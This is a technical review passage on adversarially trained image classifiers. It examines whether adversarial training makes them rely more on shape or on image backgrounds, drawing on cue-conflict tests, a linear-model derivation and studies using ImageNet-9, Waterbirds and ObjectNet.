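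A second measure gives a different result for ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the original photograph with two of the final pictures in many proportions and averaged the network's confidence in the original class. This average was 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the robust one, whereas for DeiT-S it fell from 0.68 in the standard version to 0.59 in the robust one. Part of the increase for ResNet-50 arises because the robust network's final pictures are further from their targets. When the researchers stopped the standard network's search after 200 steps, its pictures were about as far from the targets as the robust network's, and its average confidence was 0.70. This is still below 0.83, so the robust ResNet-50 does seem to keep its answer over a wider range of blends.

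Nobody labelled these pictures in a human study, and the changes go far beyond 4/255. The experiments show that both kinds of network can miss a complete change of content in a colour photograph. They don't test whether adversarial training causes such errors within the perturbation limit used in training, as it does on MNIST.

### Training that reduces the effect

If gaps in the training data allow the unwanted invariance, filling them should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits that they rotated and shifted, then attacked with ℓ∞ noise. Some of the moved digits come close to digits of another class, which makes a constant answer harder to learn when the noise budget is large. These networks agreed with people about changed digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but with large budgets they still did worse than a standard network.

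In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues had changed the loss instead. A second classifier is trained to identify the digit from the values that the main classifier doesn't use, and the network is trained to make this impossible. This forces all information about the class into the main classifier's scores. They tested the method on digits with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. After ordinary training, removing the pixel raised the error rate from zero to 57%, because the network had relied on the pixel rather than the digit. With the new loss, the error rate without the pixel was 35%. The method requires an invertible network, and Jacobsen and colleagues did not combine it with adversarial training.

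Training directly on pictures like the goose that became a dog would take a lot of computation. Balasubramanian and colleagues need 200 to 400 steps to make one, while Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps per training image. Ten steps don't bring the picture close to the dog. The search also succeeded for arbitrary pairs of classes, so teaching a network to separate geese from dogs would leave the same problem with every other class.

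## Texture and shape in robust ImageNet classifiers

A classifier that still answers "goose" when people see a dog, as in the pictures from Balasubramanian and colleagues, is ignoring the object that people see. To learn more about which parts of an ordinary picture a classifier uses, researchers can combine the outline of an object from one class with the surface of an object from another and record which class it chooses. Robust classifiers behave much more like people on this test than standard ones do, and several research groups have taken this as a step towards human vision.

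### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, from two collections. The first has 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle. The second has 48 pictures of textures, three per class, in which an animal's fur or many copies of the same object fill the frame. They merged pairs of images, one from each collection, by style transfer, which redraws one image in the fine patterns of another.

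The researchers used only objects and textures that four standard networks all classified correctly, so a network should not choose one source because it couldn't recognise the other. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of the 16 classes. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers converted the networks' scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes into scores for the same 16.

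If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. On images such as a cat with elephant skin, all four networks classified by texture more often than by shape.

A network's shape bias depends on its training data as well as its architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, its shape bias rose to 81%. Texture no longer predicted the class in those pictures, so the network had to use other features.

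### Answers that match neither cue

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 780 others would have a shape bias of 300/500, or 60%, although only 23% of its 1,280 answers matched the shape.

The score can also rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. Suppose a network gives 240 shape answers and 960 texture answers before adversarial training, for a shape bias of 20%. If the training removes most of its ability to recognise textures, it may still give 240 shape answers but only 160 texture answers, with 880 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is then 60%.

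Such answers are common. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Showing that adversarial training increases the use of shape therefore requires the number of shape answers as well as the ratio.

### Shape bias after adversarial training

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with robust versions trained on ImageNet using seven-step PGD, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 57.9%, and the other two networks lost a larger share of their accuracy.

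Chen and colleagues removed 80 images from the cue-conflict test because their shape and texture belonged to the same class. On the remaining images, the average shape bias of the three networks rose from 24.6% to 67.1% with adversarial training. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang and Zhu had already found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that robust networks rely heavily on shape, but on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. ImageNet was a harder case because it has many similar animal species that a network can tell apart by their fur or feathers.

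The six networks gave a shape or texture answer on only 669 to 877 of the remaining 1,200 images, so the score leaves out 27% to 44% of each network's answers. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested another ResNet-50 trained with the same budget. It named the shape on 44.0% of all 1,280 images, compared with 17.4% for the standard version. The robust network's higher ratio is therefore at least partly due to more shape answers.

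People named the shape on 77.6% of the images. Since their shape bias was 95.9%, they must have named neither the shape nor the texture on roughly a fifth of them. The robust ResNet-50 has closed a little under half of the original gap.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training and found that shape bias rose with each increase. Gavrikov and colleagues found the same trend for ℓ∞ training and for other network designs.

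### Scrambled pictures and silhouettes

A network's preference between shape and texture is weak evidence of how well it performs with only one of them. Chen and colleagues therefore removed either shape or texture from ordinary ImageNet photographs. To keep the comparison fair, they used only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly before the change.

To remove shape, they cut each photograph into a 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8 grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they repainted the photograph in a random style, turned every pixel black or white, or replaced the object with a silhouette. The table shows shape bias in the first column and accuracy in the others.

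| Network | Shape bias | Scrambled | Repainted | Black and white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 26.4% | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 65.3% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 25.1% | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 65.6% | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 22.2% | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
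| ResNet-50, robust | 70.4% | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

Scrambling hurts the robust networks much more than the standard ones, which is evidence that robust networks rely on some arrangement larger than a patch. Chen and colleagues take this as further evidence of reliance on shape. The arrangement could be an outline, but it could also be a rough layout of light and dark areas. Scrambling also creates straight, high-contrast borders between the pieces, which may disrupt a robust network more than a standard one.

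The robust networks mostly do better on the pictures with little texture, though the gain varies a lot. Robust ResNet-50 is three times as accurate as the standard version on black-and-white pictures, while robust GoogLeNet gains only one percentage point on those and loses one on the repainted pictures. The best robust network classifies 24% of the silhouettes correctly, even though every network had recognised all the original photographs. The silhouette test is harsh because the network had to choose a fitting class from all 1,000, and another network had cut out the silhouettes.

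### Line drawings, rotation and contrast

Gavrikov and colleagues used easier pictures, with only 16 classes to choose from, and compared the networks with people who had seen the same pictures. The robust ResNet-50 in the table was trained with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3. The robust version of XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Pictures | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | XCiT-S12, standard | XCiT-S12, robust | People |
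|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict, named by shape | 17.4% | 44.0% | 25.5% | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 31.9% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| Rotated photographs | 73.9% | 63.8% | 81.4% | 70.7% | 84.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |

A program made edge drawings from 160 object photographs by keeping only the contours. People recognise 87% of the drawings. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's score from 23.8% to 25.6% and lowered XCiT-S12's from 37.5% to 31.9%. XCiT-L12, the largest robust transformer in the study, scored 35.6%.

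Edge drawings look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on, which Geirhos and colleagues gave as a reason for preferring cue-conflict images. This difference may explain why both versions do badly on edge drawings. But silhouettes are just as different from photographs, and the robust ResNet-50 improved by 12 points on those. If adversarial training had made it use contours as people do, its score on edge drawings should have improved too.

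Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift towards shape by the scale of the patterns involved. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which attacks on standard networks exploit. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such detail, so it has to rely on coarser information, such as an object's overall form. This would also explain the difference between silhouettes and edge drawings. A silhouette is one large dark area, whereas an edge drawing consists of thin lines and has almost no coarse pattern of light and dark. Nobody has directly tested this explanation of the difference.

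Rotation and contrast tests are different because both leave the whole outline in the picture. But lowering the contrast makes every pattern fainter. An outline that differs from its background by 100/255 differs by only 10/255 at a tenth of the contrast, so a robust network may ignore it as it ignores an attacker's noise. The robust ResNet-50 loses more than half of its accuracy when the contrast is reduced and ends far below human accuracy, while the standard version stays above it.

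In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more adversarial training a ResNet-50 had, the less accurately it classified images that had been rotated or altered in similar ways. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half. Shape bias in the same five networks rose with each increase in adversarial training, so a network's measured preference for shape can grow while it becomes worse at recognising a rotated outline.

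### Detectors inside robust networks

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to see whether adversarial training adds shape detectors to a network's hidden units. The method compares the image regions where a unit responds with regions that people have labelled, using about 1,400 concepts that include objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. It then labels each unit with the concept whose regions it matches best.

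Adversarial training moved the units towards simpler concepts. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors doubled and the number of texture detectors rose by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and detectors of object parts by 26%. Across the three networks, 10% to 15% of the units changed to detecting colours or textures. Robust AlexNet had 30 fewer detectors for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people than the standard version, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Its units also responded to fewer concepts, an average of 22 each compared with 26 in the standard version.

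Robust networks give fewer texture answers even though they have more texture detectors. To see what the units contribute, Chen and colleagues switched them off one at a time and counted how many answers on cue-conflict images changed. In standard AlexNet, switching off a texture unit changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In robust AlexNet, it changed about the same number of each. The units in the robust network are general detectors of simple patterns, and the network uses them for both kinds of answer.

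The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs also has a high shape bias, more colour and texture detectors, and fewer object detectors. So two quite different kinds of training can raise the shape-bias score without producing units that detect whole shapes.

Network Dissection cannot rule out such units, however, because its concepts do not include single lines or silhouettes. It might label a unit that responds to a long contour "striped", so Chen and colleagues suggest adding lines and silhouettes to the method. Their results establish that the robust networks lost object detectors, but are weaker evidence about how those networks represent contours.

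A filter is the small pattern of weights that a unit compares with the image. Robust AlexNet's first-layer filters are smoother than the standard version's and remove much of the random noise added to a picture. Robust GoogLeNet's filters are also smoother on average, but ResNet-50's became slightly rougher, even though its shape bias rose the most. Smoother filters therefore don't explain the increase in shape bias in every network.

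### Spatial-frequency channels

If robust networks rely on coarser patterns, researchers can compare the scale of those patterns with the scale people use. Vision researchers measure scale by spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across the picture. Broad areas of light and shade have low frequencies, and fine hair has high ones. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

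Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used an old method from hearing research to find the frequencies that matter for recognition:

1. Convert ImageNet photographs to grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add noise that contains only one octave of frequencies, in one of seven bands and at one of four strengths.
3. Find, for each band, the noise strength at which accuracy on 16 classes falls to 50%.
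4. Fit a bell curve to these strengths. Its width shows how broad a range of frequencies the observer needs.

If a little noise in a band of spatial frequencies ruins recognition, the observer depends on that band. The 14 people in the study depended on a band one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, and coped well with noise at other frequencies. People use a band of similar width to read letters. The one-octave width comes from the participants' averaged data, while curves fitted to each person separately average 1.4 octaves wide.

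All 76 networks were sensitive to noise across a wider band of spatial frequencies than people, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise coarser or finer than anything people depend on therefore still disrupts the networks' answers. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in their amount of adversarial training, those with more of it had wider bands. Similarly, Gavrikov and colleagues report that accuracy on noisy pictures fell from 38% to 26% after adversarial training, compared with 55% for people.

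Across all the networks, those with a narrower band tended to have a higher shape bias. Adversarial training is an exception because it both raises shape bias and widens the band. Shape bias can evidently rise for different reasons, and in this case the width of the network's band becomes less like that of people.

How much the band widens is uncertain. The network with the widest band supposedly had an ℓ2 budget of 1, but Subramanian and colleagues' supplement lists it, along with the networks with budgets of 3 and 5, among those they could not test. All of these scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast pictures even without noise. The study may therefore provide little evidence about networks as robust as those of Chen and colleagues.

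Low contrast could also produce part of the effect. If a network classifies only 55% of the noise-free pictures correctly, a little noise at any frequency lowers its accuracy below 50%, so its band looks wide regardless of which patterns the network uses. Subramanian and colleagues measured some of the networks relative to their own noise-free accuracy and obtained very similar bands, but they do not say whether any of those networks were robust.

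They suggested that narrowing a network's band to the human one might make it more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea without adversarial training in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They first examined networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex and found that those that relied more on the human band were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

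To test whether the band was the cause, Shao and colleagues trained other networks on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs in which only the human band was intact. These networks came to rely more on that band, but they became less robust. Their internal representations also came no closer to human brain activity, so a network can use the same frequencies as people and still extract different information from them.

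### Errors on the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures, and a network that recognises objects as people do should find the same pictures hard. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues measured this by error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images on which the person and the network are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If a person is right on 90% of the images and a network on 60%, then e = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. An o of 0.66 then gives κ = 0.08/0.42, or about 0.19. A κ of 0 means that the two agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

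Gavrikov and colleagues averaged error consistency with people over 17 sets of altered pictures. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average from 0.179 to 0.239 (ℓ2) or 0.247 (ℓ∞), and XCiT-S12's from 0.195 to 0.241. These gains are small in absolute terms and may come partly from the cue-conflict images, which are among the 17 sets. Geirhos and colleagues found that error consistency on those images closely follows accuracy, and adversarial training more than doubles ResNet-50's accuracy on them.

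Sketches are a clearer case because adversarial training hardly changes accuracy on them. Geirhos and colleagues found that robust networks failed on largely the same sketches as standard networks, while people failed on different ones. The networks with the most human-like errors had trained on hundreds of millions of images. One was CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and had no adversarial training. The researchers suspect that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. If so, changing the objective would matter less than changing the data.

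### Doubts about the cue-conflict images

Some of the apparent gain in shape use could also come from the test itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly. A texture picture made of many bottles still has bottle outlines, and a strong texture can hide the shape altogether. In their study, 88 people tried to name the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on the texture, a network's failure to name it is poor evidence of a preference for shape.

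The conversion to 16 classes is another problem, because a network whose top prediction is "rabbit" counts as having recognised a cat if "cat" scores highest among the 16. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the predictions of standard networks matched the shape on 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With only the 16 classes allowed, they matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%.

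Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. Each image shows only one cue, and people agreed much more about both (0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures). The score for each image is 1 divided by the correct class's place in the network's ranking of all classes, so second place scores 1/2. The average score over the images for a cue is the network's sensitivity to that cue.

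In tests of 12 ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, the preference for shape rose strongly on the old images compared with a standard network (p = 0.00005). On the new images, it did not change significantly (p = 0.49), and neither sensitivity to shape nor sensitivity to texture increased.

This result calls for caution because Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training should affect neither cue, then took the lack of an effect as a sign that their benchmark works. If adversarial training does change the use of shape, the same result would be a sign that the benchmark fails to detect the change. The new pictures also contain no conflict between shape and texture, so they measure only how well a network recognises shapes, which could improve independently of whether it prefers shape to a competing texture.

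That distinction makes the two results compatible. Adversarial training weakens the network's response to fine texture, which changes the cue it relies on when a picture contains both texture and shape cues. The coarse layout that remains in a cue-conflict image usually belongs to the object that supplied the shape, so the network chooses that class more often. The edge drawings and the images from Kim and colleagues test whether a network can recognise an object by its form, and robust networks show little or no gain on them.

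A higher shape bias is good evidence that a network depends less on fine texture, and in this respect robust networks resemble people more. But it is not enough to show that a network perceives shape as people do. People recognise the same outline when it is thin, pale or tilted, and robust networks are often no better at this than standard ones, or worse. Coarse layout also includes an object's surroundings in a photograph. The objects in the cue-conflict test came from pictures with plain white backgrounds, so a network that relies on scenery can still have a high shape bias.

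## Reliance on image backgrounds

A spurious feature is a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the object, such as the water in most photographs of ducks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make classifiers rely on backgrounds more than standard training does. This was unexpected because several earlier papers had attributed adversarial examples to spurious features, which implied that adversarial training should reduce reliance on them.

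### The adversarial loss of a linear model

Moayeri and colleagues first derived the effect in a linear model that predicts a number Y instead of a class. Each input X is a list of features with Gaussian values and covariance matrix Σ, and

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

The brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. W is noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are nonzero only for the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core features are known. A model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, and its loss is the squared error.

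An attacker may add any δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε to the input. The average loss under the worst such attack follows in five steps:

1. Without an attack, the error is r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The attack changes it by ⟨δ, θ⟩.
2. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ reaches the limit. The attacker picks the sign that enlarges the error, so the worst error is |r| + ε‖θ‖q.
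3. Squaring and averaging gives E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖q · E|r| + ε²‖θ‖q².
4. The error r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w². Therefore E[r²] = σ² and E|r| = c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80.
5. Writing σ² as c₁²σ² + c₂σ², with c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.36, turns the sum into

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

The ordinary error σ is smallest at θ = θ*, where the model ignores the spurious features. The term ε‖θ‖q is the most an attacker can change the prediction, and it penalizes large weights. The q-norm is the dual of the attacker's p-norm. It is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker, the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker, and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attacker.

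An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift one feature by 0.5 or two features by 0.35 each. If the model splits its reliance between a core and a spurious feature, the attacker has to split the budget too and does less damage. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by 0.5 at once, so relying on a second feature doesn't protect the model in this way.

In an invented example with two features, the label equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The core and spurious features each have unit variance, their correlation is 0.8, and ε = 0.5. The best weights that use only the core feature are then about (0.93, 0). The table compares their loss with that of weights (0.7, 0.2), which also use the spurious feature.

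| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.044 | 0.284 | 0.298 | 0.397 |

For the mixed weights, σ² = 0.3² + 0.2² − 2 · 0.8 · 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.044, so σ is about 0.21, compared with 0.12 for the core feature alone. Without an attacker, the mixed weights therefore have about three times the squared error. But an ℓ2 attacker can move their prediction by only 0.5 · √(0.7² + 0.2²) = 0.364, compared with 0.465 for the core-only weights, which more than offsets the larger ordinary error. An ℓ∞ attacker can move it by 0.5 · (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.45, which is hardly an improvement on 0.465.

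The result for ℓ∞ depends on the scale of the features. If the spurious feature's values were three times as large, a weight of 0.067 would influence the prediction as much as 0.2 did before. The mixed weights' loss under an ℓ∞ attack would then fall to 0.319, slightly below the loss for the core feature alone. This is the linear counterpart of the coarse pattern in the first section, which survived an ℓ∞ attack because of its amplitude.

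Moayeri and colleagues numerically minimised the loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features by their share of the sum of squared weights. For example, a core weight of 0.7 and a spurious weight of 0.2 give a share of 7.5%. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget, but under ℓ∞ attacks it rose only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they then disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

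The derivation assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a bird and the lake behind it, but it doesn't cover cases where the spurious feature is the object's own colour.

### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

To look for the effect in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 robust classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Robust training had made them much less accurate. The standard ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.1% for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5% for the one with the largest ℓ∞ budget.

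Two of the tests measure accuracy on pictures that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects both the object and the background. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, contains photographs of household objects taken in people's own homes, against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on each of these sets by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio for ImageNet-C was about the same in all the networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower in the robust ones. They concluded that adversarial training does extra harm only when a change in the pictures breaks a spurious correlation.

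However, the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to allow for differences in accuracy between networks. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that ImageNet accuracy predicts ObjectNet accuracy very well (r² = 0.95). But the relation is a straight line on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). If the move to ObjectNet divided every network's odds by 5.3, a network with 75% ImageNet accuracy, or odds of 3 to 1, would get 36% of the ObjectNet pictures right, and one with 55% accuracy would get 19% right. The ratio would fall from 0.48 to 0.34, even though both networks' odds changed by the same factor.

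Taori and colleagues recommend comparing a network's accuracy with the accuracy the line predicts. They say the notable exceptions on ObjectNet are some networks trained on far more data.

ObjectNet also changes more than the background, since its objects are often rotated. Geirhos and colleagues found that robust ResNet-50s classify rotated pictures worse the more adversarial training they have had. A low score may therefore come from how the network handles the object itself, so tests that alter only the background are better evidence of reliance on the background.

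### Noise and exchanged backgrounds

One test of reliance on backgrounds adds noise either to the object or to everything else and compares the losses in accuracy. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more, the network depends more on the object. Moayeri and colleagues ran this test on two datasets in which the relevant regions are marked. RIVAL10 draws on 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten, and Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000. The researchers adjusted the scores for differences in the networks' general sensitivity to noise.

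With ℓ2 training, the relative importance of the object fell on both datasets as the budget grew. With ℓ∞ training, it fell on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the background features explains the difference. RIVAL10's ten very different classes tend to have very different backgrounds, whereas among the 1,000 classes of Salient ImageNet-1M, a small change may be enough to make one class's background look like another's. An ℓ∞ attacker could then make the background indicate the wrong class, and training would discourage the model from using it. They didn't measure the scale of these features, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

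To build ImageNet-9, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes such as dog, fish and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Pasting leaves rough edges in both versions, so their effects should largely cancel out.

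Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same design. The gap was 9.7% of accuracy on same-class backgrounds for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer to separate land birds from waterbirds. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard network did. On both datasets the gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget.

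### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

Robust networks are less accurate, and less accurate networks may rely on backgrounds for reasons unrelated to attacks. Xiao and colleagues' results for three ImageNet networks without adversarial training show how much the gap can vary.

| Standard network | ImageNet | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
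| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |

MobileNet-v3 loses 19.5% of its accuracy when the backgrounds become random, slightly more than the robust ResNet-50 (18.9%), so a drop this large can occur without adversarial training. Accuracy doesn't determine the size of the drop either, because EfficientNet-b0 is almost as accurate as ResNet-50 but has twice the drop.

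The ℓ2- and ℓ∞-trained networks of Moayeri and colleagues form pairs with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, but background reliance increases more often and by a larger amount with ℓ2. If lower accuracy were the only cause, the increase should be about the same for both norms. The linear model also predicts a larger increase with ℓ2.

This order complicates the hopeful reading of adversarial training, because ℓ2 training seems to produce more features shared with people but also produces more dependence on image backgrounds. ℓ2-trained networks resisted unfamiliar attacks better than ℓ∞-trained ones, and in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, their alterations to images changed people's answers more.

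A gap can grow because a network has become worse at recognising objects, even if it has learned nothing more about backgrounds. Suppose that in an image of a dog in front of a coral reef, the dog provides evidence of strength 5 for "dog" and the reef provides evidence of strength 2 for "fish". If adversarial training stops the network from using the fine detail of the fur, leaving only 1.5 for "dog", the answer changes to "fish", although the evidence from the reef is still 2. Accuracy on backgrounds alone would help to distinguish weaker object recognition from greater use of backgrounds. In the table, ResNet-50 is more accurate than MobileNet-v3 on backgrounds alone but has less than half its gap, presumably because it recognises the objects better. Moayeri and colleagues used only the two versions with objects, so their gaps show that the balance has shifted towards the background, but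 not whether the evidence from the background grew or the evidence from the object weakened.

### Cues that raise robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by tinting most images in five classes red and most images in the other five green. They then trained ResNet-18s on these images in the standard way. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate on test images tinted in the same way, and their advantage was up to four times as large under adversarial attack.

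The tint adds 0.25 to one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget can't remove it. The tint alone doesn't identify a class, but a model can use it to rule out half of them, even under attack. A change in brightness had the same effect.

The researchers repeated the experiment with backgrounds and robust networks. They trained each network further on ImageNet-9 pictures with either same-class or random backgrounds, then tested it on the same kind of picture, both without an attack and under attack within its original perturbation budget. Every network was more accurate with same-class backgrounds than with random ones, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack. Using the background will therefore raise a robust classifier's score on a benchmark that takes its training and test images from the same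 source.

These experiments show that a strong spurious feature can protect a classifier from adversarial examples as long as the feature stays correlated with the label. They don't refute the older claim that some spurious features cause adversarial examples.

### Wide networks, transformers and later theory

Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on 15 other robust networks of six designs and got broadly the same results. A WideResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap one and a half times as large as the standard version's. But some ℓ∞-trained WideResNets had smaller gaps than the standard one. The linear theory explains how ℓ∞ training can leave a spurious feature unused, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why ℓ∞-trained networks would rely on such a feature less than standard networks do.

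Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) give a possible answer in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They consider a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and describe each feature by its separability, the distance between the two classes on that feature relative to its spread. They fit a classifier, adversarially perturb the training data against it, fit a second classifier to the perturbed data, and test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

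If the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature and strongly correlated with the label, alterations of either norm can make the second classifier worse, as Moayeri and colleagues would expect. But ℓ∞ alterations can make it better if the correlation is only moderate or the core feature is easier to separate. Experiments with adversarial training itself, where the attack adapts at every step, gave similar results. All of these experiments used two-dimensional synthetic data. Wang and colleagues say separability is hard to measure in real data, so nobody can yet check whether it explains the WideResNets' behavior.

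All 35 robust networks in the 2022 study are convolutional. Vision transformers with standard training depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds less and less related to them, judging relatedness by how similar the object and background classes are in trained classifiers' representations. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and the least related backgrounds in 35 convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP models. Their study was not designed to measure the effect of adversarial training.

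In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) found that all 14 of their standard architectures, including transformers, recognised objects better in fitting scenes than in unfitting ones. They also examined a robust ResNet-50 and a robust vision transformer but, according to their description, tested these only on 14 other properties. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds therefore still comes only from convolutional networks.

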